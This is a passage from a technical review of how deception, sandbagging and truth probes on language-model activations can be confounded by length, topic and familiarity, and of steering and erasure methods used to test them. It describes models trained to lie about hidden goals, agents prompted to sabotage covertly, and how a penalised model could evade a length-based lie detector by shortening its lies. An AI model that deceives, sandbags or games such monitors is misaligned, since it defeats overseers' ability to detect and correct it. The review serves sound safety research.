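The interpretation of the first row depends on which concept the probe is meant to detect. Sarcastic answers and wrong answers are false, so a probe for false statements should flag them. But it would be a poor probe for the intent to deceive, which is what Gupta and colleagues were testing for. Flagging the recital is harder to justify this way, since an actor's line asserts nothing. The recital's system prompt also mentions "a fabricated excuse", so the probes could be responding to the topic.

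The low rates in the last row are less reassuring than they look. The alien in the paper's example correctly says that Russia is the largest country. The translations are in Spanish, and a probe trained on English might give them low scores regardless of their content. The paraphrases can include honest remarks about the rewording, which lower the score because Gupta and colleagues averaged it over the whole answer. Role play alone can't explain the 96% rate for the peasant, because the same probe flagged the alien much less often.

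False-positive rates also depend on the threshold. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a mistake in the released code that sets it. The original study had reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-positive rate, and correcting the mistake reduced the share caught to 73.2%. A threshold that was too low would also have inflated the false positives on any stress test that used it. Comparing the scores of recited lies and real lies with an AUROC, which doesn't use a threshold, would avoid this problem.

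### Removing the evidence from the text

Another way to test a deception probe is to remove the text that reveals the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) did this for probes that detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. System prompts and written reasoning often state what the model is about to do. Filtering out these tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

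The size of this fall can be interpreted in more than one way. An instruction to underperform is a confound if the probe only detects its wording, but it also causes the model to underperform, so removing it from the prompt could remove the behaviour as well. If the researchers left the instruction in the prompt and only hid its tokens from the probe, activations at later tokens could still carry information about it, and the fall would understate how much the probe depended on the text.

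The study therefore also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. An AUROC of 0.51 is almost the same as random ranking. This is the more convincing result, though fine-tuning could also have changed the activations in ways that would make a good probe fail.

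*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. Those words clearly mattered, but losing them would only have reduced the AUROC to about 0.5. Something else in the edited texts must have pushed the scores the wrong way, so it is hard to tell from this result how much the probes relied on keywords.

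Cooney and colleagues asked whether the trained models in such tests are lying. A model that has learned to deny a habit may have no representation of the habit, and then there is no lie to detect. They trained 13 models with hidden habits and kept only answers where the model stated the truth in its written reasoning and then denied it in its visible answer. For example, one model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female, then denied knowing the user's gender.

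A probe like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did badly on these lies. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so much of the failure came from the threshold. The probe was also near chance when the researchers instructed a model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, without training it to do so. This suggests that the probe can't detect this kind of lie, whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it.

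### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested new probes on some of the same models and got much better results. Their tests also give the strongest evidence that a deception probe can detect more than properties of the text. They call a falsehood *introspective* if a reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether the model believes what it says.

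Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 types. In most of them, the assistant first gives an honest or a false answer, then replies honestly or falsely to a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The four combinations are equally common wherever possible. In 39,250 transcripts, the final reply is stock text that appears under both labels, so its wording can't reveal the label. The researchers also balanced length by removing transcripts until the share of lies was about the same for short and long replies within each type, allowing a deviation of 6 percentage points. If half of a type's transcripts are lies, a classifier that uses only a reply's length band could reach an AUROC of at most about 0.56.

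At test time, they usually append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", insert the reply "Yes." or "No.", and take the difference:

contrast = s("Yes.") − s("No.").

The contrast cancels any nuisance that adds the same amount to both scores, even one that nobody has identified, but it doesn't remove a nuisance that changes how the model processes the reply itself. The tests covered several kinds of probe, including an average of linear probes from different layers and an "axial" probe, a small transformer that reads six layers at once. Most of the main results come from the axial probe.

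The first introspective test used multiple-choice questions that the model answered with the same letter ten times out of ten. The researchers then added a hint that the answer key marked a particular option as correct. An answer counted as honest if the hint named the model's usual choice, and as a lie if the hint named another option and the model argued for it. The researchers kept only visible answers that didn't mention the key, and compared lies with honest answers to the same question. The axial probe's AUROC was close to 1 in Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, even without the written reasoning.

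This rules out topic and the presence of a hint as confounds. But the model's consistent choice is presumably correct most of the time, so its lies usually support wrong answers and its honest texts right ones. A probe could therefore do well by detecting bad arguments, as could a knowledgeable reader of the transcript. Questions on which the model is consistently wrong and the hint is right would settle whether the probe detects lying or wrong answers, because there the lies would support the right answer.

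The second test uses 90 politically sensitive questions that models from Chinese developers often answer falsely. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for all four kinds of probe on every model except the smallest. A judge model labelled the answers, and the researchers kept only those it rated clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of the answers. The truthful answers came from 2 to 22 questions, depending on the model. A probe might therefore have recognised a few easy questions rather than deception, and an AUROC calculated within each question would be much better evidence.

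In the third test, eight fine-tuned models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, answer whether they have a particular hidden goal. A model lies when it denies its own goal and is honest when it denies another model's goal. The "self-report" in the table measures how much more likely the model is to give the reply that admits the lie than the one that denies it, and doesn't use a probe.

| Hidden goal or habit | Linear probes | Axial probe | Self-report |
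|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting a cloud company | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Protecting animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flattering certain researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Inventing citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assuming the user is male | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Assuming the user is female | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Underperforming at maths | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

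Within each model, topic correlates with the label because all of the lies are about one goal and all of the honest denials are about others. But topic alone can't explain the whole table. If topic affected the score in the same way for every model, a high-scoring topic would raise the AUROC for the one model that lies about it and lower it for the rest, so the AUROCs would average about 0.5.

Familiarity is a subtler confound. Each model's training dealt mainly with its own goal, so the activations might show that a question is about familiar material, which would correlate with lying in all eight models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the first model in the table in a way that tests this. It promotes the cloud company only if the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. For a free customer it behaves normally, so the same denial is true. The probe, the model and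 the questions are the same in both cases.

At a threshold set to give at most 2% false positives, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free customers. This is the best evidence in the study that a probe's score can track lying. But the AUROC for free customers was 0.745, not the 0.5 expected if the score depended only on lying, because the model's true denials about the cloud company still tended to score higher than its true denials about other goals. Either the probe responds to familiar material, or some trace of the goal remains active for free customers. The study has no such control for the other seven models, and an effect of this size could account for a good part of their AUROCs, which range from 0.81 to 0.94.

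In another comparison, two models denied the same goal, one truthfully and the other falsely, and the probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The topic is the same but the model differs, so a probe that detected which fine-tuning was active could also succeed. The researchers asked the models about one another's goals, so they could combine the two comparisons. With two models and two goals, neither the model nor the topic alone predicts which denials are lies.

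The weak result for maths rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when an example of the model's hidden habit came earlier in the conversation. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had not been aware of the habit in the original test. But the example also puts a deliberately wrong answer into the transcript, so the model's later denial contradicts visible text and is no longer purely introspective.

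The median AUROC in the self-report column was 0.91, the same as the axial probe's, so in most of these cases the probe recovered little that the model's reply probabilities didn't already show.

### Using a confounded probe as a monitor

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that it has no hidden goal. The weak hope is that they will help catch bad behaviour alongside other tools, which a detector can do even if it responds to something that is only correlated with lying.

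The weak hope is reasonable as long as the correlation holds in use. In the example of 1,000 texts, 80% of the lies and 20% of the honest answers are long. Suppose a deployed model gives 10,000 answers, ten of which are lies, and these percentages stay the same. A probe that detects only length then flags about 2,000 answers, including eight of the ten lies. More than 99% of the flagged answers are honest, but a reviewer who can check only a fifth of the answers would find eight lies by using the probe and an average of two by choosing at random. If lies and honest answers were long equally often, the probe would do no better than random choice.

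Because ordinary traffic is mostly honest, a company can measure a probe's false alarm rate in advance and adjust the threshold. Measuring how many lies the probe catches requires real lies, and Cooney and colleagues point out that there are no examples of the cases that matter most, in which a highly capable model lies to hide its own aims. Researchers instead use instructed or trained lies, whose length, wording and setting they chose themselves, so a correlation between length and lying in these tests may not hold for real lies. Penalising a model whenever a length-based probe raises an alarm could also remove the correlation, because the model can avoid the penalty by telling shorter lies.

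Whether a confound is tolerable therefore depends on where the probe is used. A coding agent seldom recites scripts or plays games that call for wrong answers, so a probe that flags nearly all such text might still work well there. In an interactive fiction app, the same probe would constantly raise false alarms.

A monitor that reads activations should also outperform one that reads text, since anyone can count words or tokens without access to the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two on AI agents whose prompts told them to pursue a secret task while doing a user's work. In one set of environments, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the best text monitor given only the agents' actions had 0.977. The difference was larger at a 1% false alarm rate, where one probe detected at least 25 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's sabotage steps than a text monitor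 did. The text monitor wasn't given the agent's prompt, so some of this advantage could come from activations that reflect the secret instruction. An agent that developed a harmful goal on its own would have no such instruction.

Fewer uses of evaluation-awareness probes remain valid when the probe is confounded. A probe that detects benchmark format could help test designers find prompts that look artificial, although a text classifier would probably do just as well. The probe can't show that one model is more aware of tests than another, or that a model behaved well because it didn't notice a test. Those claims are about the model's state, and a correlation with the prompt's format doesn't support them, even if it holds for every prompt.

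## Experiments that change the activations themselves

Editing a text can't isolate the direction a probe uses, so researchers also change the activations directly. They run the model on a text, alter the activation vector at a chosen layer and token position, and let the remaining layers compute the output from the altered vector. The text stays the same, so any difference in the output must come from the alteration.

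### Erasing, replacing and steering

Let w be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let h be the activations, measured from their average. The number w·h is then the text's position along the probe's direction. The simplest versions of the three common operations differ only in what they do to this number:

| Operation | New activations | Position along w afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | h − (w·h)w | 0 |
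| Replacing | h + (t − w·h)w | t, a chosen value |
| Steering | h + αw | α higher than before |

In a replacement, t is usually a value typical of the opposite class, so that a lie gets the position of an honest answer.

Erasing one direction is often not enough, because others may also predict the concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed *iterative null-space projection*, or INLP, in *Null It Out*:

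1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Subtract the part of each activation vector that lies along the probe's direction. What remains is in the probe's null space, where the probe gives every text the same score.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until probes do no better than guessing.

AlterRep, a replacement method, uses the same series of probes but moves the activations to the opposite side of each probe's boundary. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, describes an experiment that used AlterRep to change how BERT encoded the boundaries of relative clauses. The change affected whether BERT chose a verb that agreed with its subject, which suggests that BERT uses those boundaries.

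### Decodable but unused

Two studies did the most to establish that a model may not use the information a probe can decode. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense couldn't help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the models' activations. Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors, so it was there whether or not the task needed it.

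Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties by erasing them from its activations with INLP and measuring how much its word predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much erasing that property hurt the predictions. For example, a probe could detect where phrases begin and end, but BERT predicted words almost as well without that information. INLP may have to remove many directions to erase a property, which could hurt predictions whatever those directions represent, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

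A finding that a model encodes a concept but doesn't use it can result from a confounded probe. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) studies the difference between "Larry caused the car to stop", which suggests that he stopped it in an unusual way, and "Larry stopped the car", which doesn't. A probe separated the two kinds of sentence with an accuracy of 96.7% to 100%, depending on the layer, so the model seemed to represent a distinction that it didn't use. But probes also reached 87.5% to 97.5% on sentences such as "The chef wanted the butter to melt", which have a similar structure but don't suggest anything unusual. The original probe had mostly detected sentence structure, so there was little evidence that the model represented the distinction.

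A model can represent a concept without using it for the task at hand, so high probe accuracy combined with little effect on behaviour doesn't show that the probe relies on a confound in the dataset. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) mistakenly proposes to treat this combination as evidence of a confound.

### Steering along a direction that mixes concept and length

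Steering a model along a probe's direction tests only whether later layers respond to that direction. When the output changes, researchers often conclude that the model uses the concept, which also assumes that the direction represents the concept rather than something else.

Suppose the concept moves the activations along u and length moves them along v, with u and v perpendicular. A probe trained on data where lies are longer might have the direction w = 0.8u + 0.6v. Steering by α = 5 then moves the activations 4 units along the concept and 3 units along length. If the output changes by a for each unit of the concept and by b for each unit of length, the total change is

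5 × (0.8a + 0.6b) = 4a + 3b.

A total of 3 could equally mean that the model uses only the concept (a = 0.75, b = 0) or only length (a = 0, b = 1).

Merzouk and colleagues shortened the average answer by almost a third by steering along the direction of a length probe. If a model makes false claims at a constant rate per token, shortening its answers this much would also remove almost a third of its false claims. A researcher steering along a "deception" direction with a large length component could easily see fewer false claims only because the answers were shorter, and wrongly conclude that the model had become more honest.

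*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* gives a real example with two other properties. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and plausible if its conclusion sounds true. Models represent the two along closely aligned directions. Steering with the plausibility vector changed the models' judgements of validity, and steering with the validity vector changed their judgements of plausibility. An experimenter who tested only validity could have mistaken a plausibility vector for one that carries validity. (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava also combine probes with causal tests of logical validity in *When Decodability Is Not Enough*, from September 2026.)

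A steering vector may change a model's behaviour without resembling the model's own representation of the concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared vectors from four steering methods with the features that a sparse autoencoder found in Gemma-2-2B. The vectors that changed behaviour most were nearly perpendicular to the features specific to the concept. Vectors from other methods seemed to match some features, mostly ones for formatting and syntax.

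### How erasing a concept can damage length

Erasure has a similar problem, because INLP removes whatever its probes read. Kumar and colleagues, who showed that a maximum-margin probe can give weight to a nuisance it doesn't need, prove a theorem about what happens when INLP uses such a probe. The four texts from that earlier example show how it works. The best-margin probe weights deception and length equally, so the first INLP step subtracts the average of the two coordinates from each:

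| Text | Deception, length before | Deception, length after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant short lie | 3, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Subtle long lie | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Borderline short honest answer | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Clear long honest answer | −3, 1 | −2, 2 |

Suppose a later layer doesn't use deception, only the length coordinate, to tell long texts from short ones. Before the erasure, it classifies all four texts correctly. Afterwards, two of them have a length of 0, so its accuracy on those two is no better than chance. Someone running an amnesic test would conclude from this loss of accuracy that the layer had been using deception.

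The step hasn't removed deception either, since the blatant lie and the clear honest answer still differ. A second probe would find that difference, and erasing its direction would set both coordinates of all four texts to zero. That would leave no length information, even though length never predicted lying in these texts.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers activations in which the concept and the other features start out in separate dimensions. Under the conditions of their lemma, the first projection mixes the two sets of features, and later projections can't undo the mixing. If the probe put no weight on the concept, the first projection would damage only the other features. Each projection that removes something new also shrinks the activations, so enough projections can destroy all the information. In their experiments, INLP removed more of the features needed for the main task as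 their correlation with the concept grew, until the main-task classifier did no better than chance.

### LEACE and its link to residualization

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the repeated projections with a single formula in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure). They prove that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activations. ("Better" here refers to any convex training loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises.) LEACE equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula is

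h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the class means, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations and μ their overall mean. The fraction uses the activations to estimate the text's class, and the formula then subtracts the corresponding share of the class difference.

LEACE leaves the length coordinate of the four texts above unchanged, because lies and honest answers have the same average length there. In the 1,000 texts used earlier, the average length is 0.8 with the concept and 0.2 without it. If the activations consist of just the concept and the length, LEACE subtracts 0.3 from the length coordinate of every text with the concept and adds 0.3 to that of every text without it. A model that used only length would then produce different outputs. Any method with the LEACE guarantee has to change the length information in such cases, because a linear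 probe can use length to predict the concept as long as the average lengths differ.

*LEACE* also describes a version that uses each text's true label instead of estimating it from the activations:

h′ = h − δ(C − C̄),

where C is the label, 1 or 0, and C̄ its average. This is residualization with the concept as the regressor, because regressing an activation dimension on a yes-or-no label gives a slope equal to the difference between the class means. Residualizing on length, as in the earlier adjustments, is therefore label-using erasure of length, with the token count as the label.

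The version that uses labels changes the activations less on average, but it needs a label for every text, while ordinary LEACE works on unlabelled text once fitted. Both versions guarantee only that a linear probe can't detect the concept. The model may still be able to use it, because the later layers are nonlinear and, like the nonlinear classifiers in the brain-imaging studies, might exploit traces that a linear correction leaves or creates.

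### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention should change all of the concept and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well interventions meet both requirements. They trained separate "validation" probes to estimate the probability of each value of a property from the activations. Let d be the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

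- *Completeness* of a replacement is 1 − d, where d compares the validation probe's probabilities after the intervention with certainty in the new value. Erasing a two-valued concept should leave the probe at 50–50, so completeness is 1 − 2d, where d is the distance from 50–50.
- *Selectivity* is 1 − d/m, where d is how far the probabilities for another property moved and m is the furthest they could have moved.
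- *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using Wikipedia sentences with a masked verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". BERT should choose "locks" because "boy" is singular. The interventions targeted the number of the subject (singular or plural). The property that should have stayed the same was the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys". The two numbers were correlated in the data used to fit the interventions, as they are in ordinary text, but not in the data for the validation probes. These are the results in BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

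| Method | Operation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient-based methods | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep was the most reliable method in layers 10 and 11, while the gradient-based methods did best in layers 1 to 9. No method was reliable in every layer. Making an intervention stronger eventually lowered its selectivity, so completely changing one noun's number usually changed the other noun's number too. More reliable interventions generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. BERT originally chose the correct verb 98.6% of the time, and most settings of AlterRep reduced this to nearly zero.

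Canby and colleagues conclude that replacing a concept is a better test than erasing it. One reason they give is that the subject of a sentence is always either singular or plural, so erasing its number, rather than switching it, produces activations unlike any that the model normally computes.

However, their measure may understate how well erasure works. Suppose that after an erasure, the validation probe gives 90% to singular for half of the texts and 90% to plural for the rest, but is right only half the time. Its predictions no longer contain any information about the subject, yet completeness would be only 0.2 because the probe still gives 90% to one answer for each text. Training new probes on the altered activations would be a better test of erasure.

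This study also measures selectivity against only one other property, so an intervention could have a selectivity of 1 and still change the sentence's apparent length. Using the same method on a deception probe would require a validation probe for length, trained on texts where length and lying are unrelated.

### Effects through a route the model does not normally use

An intervention can produce the expected behaviour by activating something that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, (F, 0). The first contains the concept, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output but is 0 for every normal text. The model therefore doesn't use the concept.

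Now take the direction halfway between the two coordinates, and replace a text's position along it with the position of a text whose concept value is F′. The activations become

(F + (F′ − F)/2, (F′ − F)/2).

The second coordinate is no longer 0, so the output changes in proportion to the difference in the concept. The intervention has copied the concept into a coordinate that never contains it in normal use, which makes the model appear to use the concept. Erasing the mixed direction would also change the output. Erasing each coordinate separately would reveal the problem in this example, because neither erasure has any effect.

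### Which parts of a truth probe matter

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which components of a working probe affect the model's behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true or false. A truth probe on the activations at the end of the prompt separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature.

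The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Tiwari and colleagues next removed sets of 16 features, counted how often the model's answer switched, and measured the relative shift in the probe's score. "Shared" features rank high in both rankings.

| What they removed | Answers switched | Shift in probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | – |
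| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features the answer is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The set in the second row accounts for how active each feature is, as well as how closely it aligns with the probe. A feature can point in nearly the same direction as the probe but seldom be active, so removing it rarely has an effect. A probe's weights therefore don't show which features the model uses.

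Removing the whole direction switched almost a fifth of the answers, and the 16 features that moved the probe's score most had the largest effect of any set of 16. The results therefore don't show that the model ignores what the probe reads, though the study's title might suggest this. The shared features had a smaller advantage when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other. In that test, removing shared features switched 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe.

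The random features are a weak control. A sparse autoencoder activates only a few of its features on any text, so removing 16 at random usually leaves the activations almost unchanged. Random features with similar levels of activity would be a fairer comparison.

It is also unclear which property the shared features represent. In a sample of 800 statements, removing them switched 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers to "False" and 4 of its 90 "False" answers to "True". Tiwari and colleagues see the consistent direction of the switches as a sign that the features control the answer, but the model had given few "False" answers that could switch. A feature that makes the model more likely to output the word "True", whatever the statement, could produce the same pattern.

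The answers were all a single word, so a change in answer length can't explain the switches. The model's internal estimate of length could still have affected which of the two words it chose, though there is no particular reason to expect that.

### Controls for the direction

The usual comparison for steering or erasure is with a random direction of the same size. Sahoo and colleagues' steering result for reasoning modes failed this test. But passing it proves little, because a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions probably has little to do with anything the model computes.

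*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that using random directions as a comparison can mislead. The experiments added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models were then asked to explain their answers, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether the explanation depended on which option the expert had named. In one model, a direction fitted to the named option had an R² of 0.95, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry in all three repetitions. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect came from the fitting procedure and not from the expert's choice.

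Copying whole activations between runs gave a similar result. Inserting activations from a run with the same expert opinion changed the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194, and inserting activations from a run with a different opinion changed them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whatever they contained.

However, scrambled labels don't detect a length confound, and neither do the random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control task. A direction that encoded only length would still have a larger effect than one fitted to scrambled labels.

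Steering along a *length-only direction* tests how much of the effect comes from length. This direction should come from texts in which the concept doesn't vary, such as honest answers of different lengths, because a length direction fitted to confounded data would contain some of the concept. In the earlier example, steering by 5 along w included 3 units of length and changed the output by 3. The control is to steer by 3 along v alone. Length explains the whole effect if the output again changes by 3, and none of it if the output doesn't change. A useful second test can also subtract the length direction from w and steer along what remains. Both comparisons assume that effects add up, which is more realistic for small pushes than for large ones.

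The size of each edit also needs checking, because erasing one direction can remove much more than erasing another, even if both have length 1. The amount depends on how far the activations extend along each direction. A fourth model in Eftekharizadeh's study met the criteria for a real effect on one measure, but the edits differed in size, so the result was hard to interpret.

### Controls for the output

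Researchers also need to measure what else changes in the output, especially its length. If steering against a deception direction shortens answers by 30%, they can steer along the length-only direction just enough to shorten answers by the same amount, then compare how often the model lies in each case. Comparing steered and unsteered answers of equal length is riskier, because the intervention affects length, and selecting on length can introduce the bias described earlier for mediators.

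Steering can also break the generated text. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, steered it, and used an automatic check to see which instruction it followed. One setting scored 0.276 on this check, although 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. The study also found that a direction can separate the classes well and still steer poorly. The direction that best separated them reached only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition, while an average of several probes' directions reached 0.530.

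Another easy check is to push the activations both ways along a direction. If the direction represents correctness, adding it and subtracting it should have opposite effects. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that the effect of a "correctness" direction depended on the size of the push and not on its sign, and that the few answers that changed were mostly the same borderline ones. A refusal direction in the same study did affect whether the model began to refuse, but a refusal probe refitted to the activations just before a normalisation step was equally accurate and had only half the effect on behaviour.

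Running the whole analysis on a network with random weights can reveal problems in the method. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of such networks, which haven't learned anything.

### When nothing changes

An intervention that leaves a model's output unchanged is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept, because the intervention itself may be faulty. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checks for this with a test that should succeed if the intervention works. The researchers pushed the activations towards a different answer just before the model stated one. None of the 400 answers changed, so they declared the experiment uninterpretable, as they had planned to do in that case. Elsewhere, the push did change the next token in 20 of 400 cases.

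In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the truth perfectly while the model was lying to a rival, but small pushes along the probe's direction, up to 8.6% of the typical size of the activations, had no consistent effect. Without a push, the model never told rivals the truth, so the test could have detected only an increase in honesty, which might have required a larger push.

Null results are easier to interpret in small models trained on artificial tasks. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* trained models on sequences of balanced brackets, whose correct structure is known exactly. Probes could decode the nesting depth, the distance between brackets and the bracket that had to close next, but interventions showed that these signals had different causal roles. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested whether Gemma's choices reflect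 a bias known from human gambling. A probe could decode the relevant condition, but steering did not control the choices. The researchers say this result may be specific to numerical answers, that bias or Gemma.
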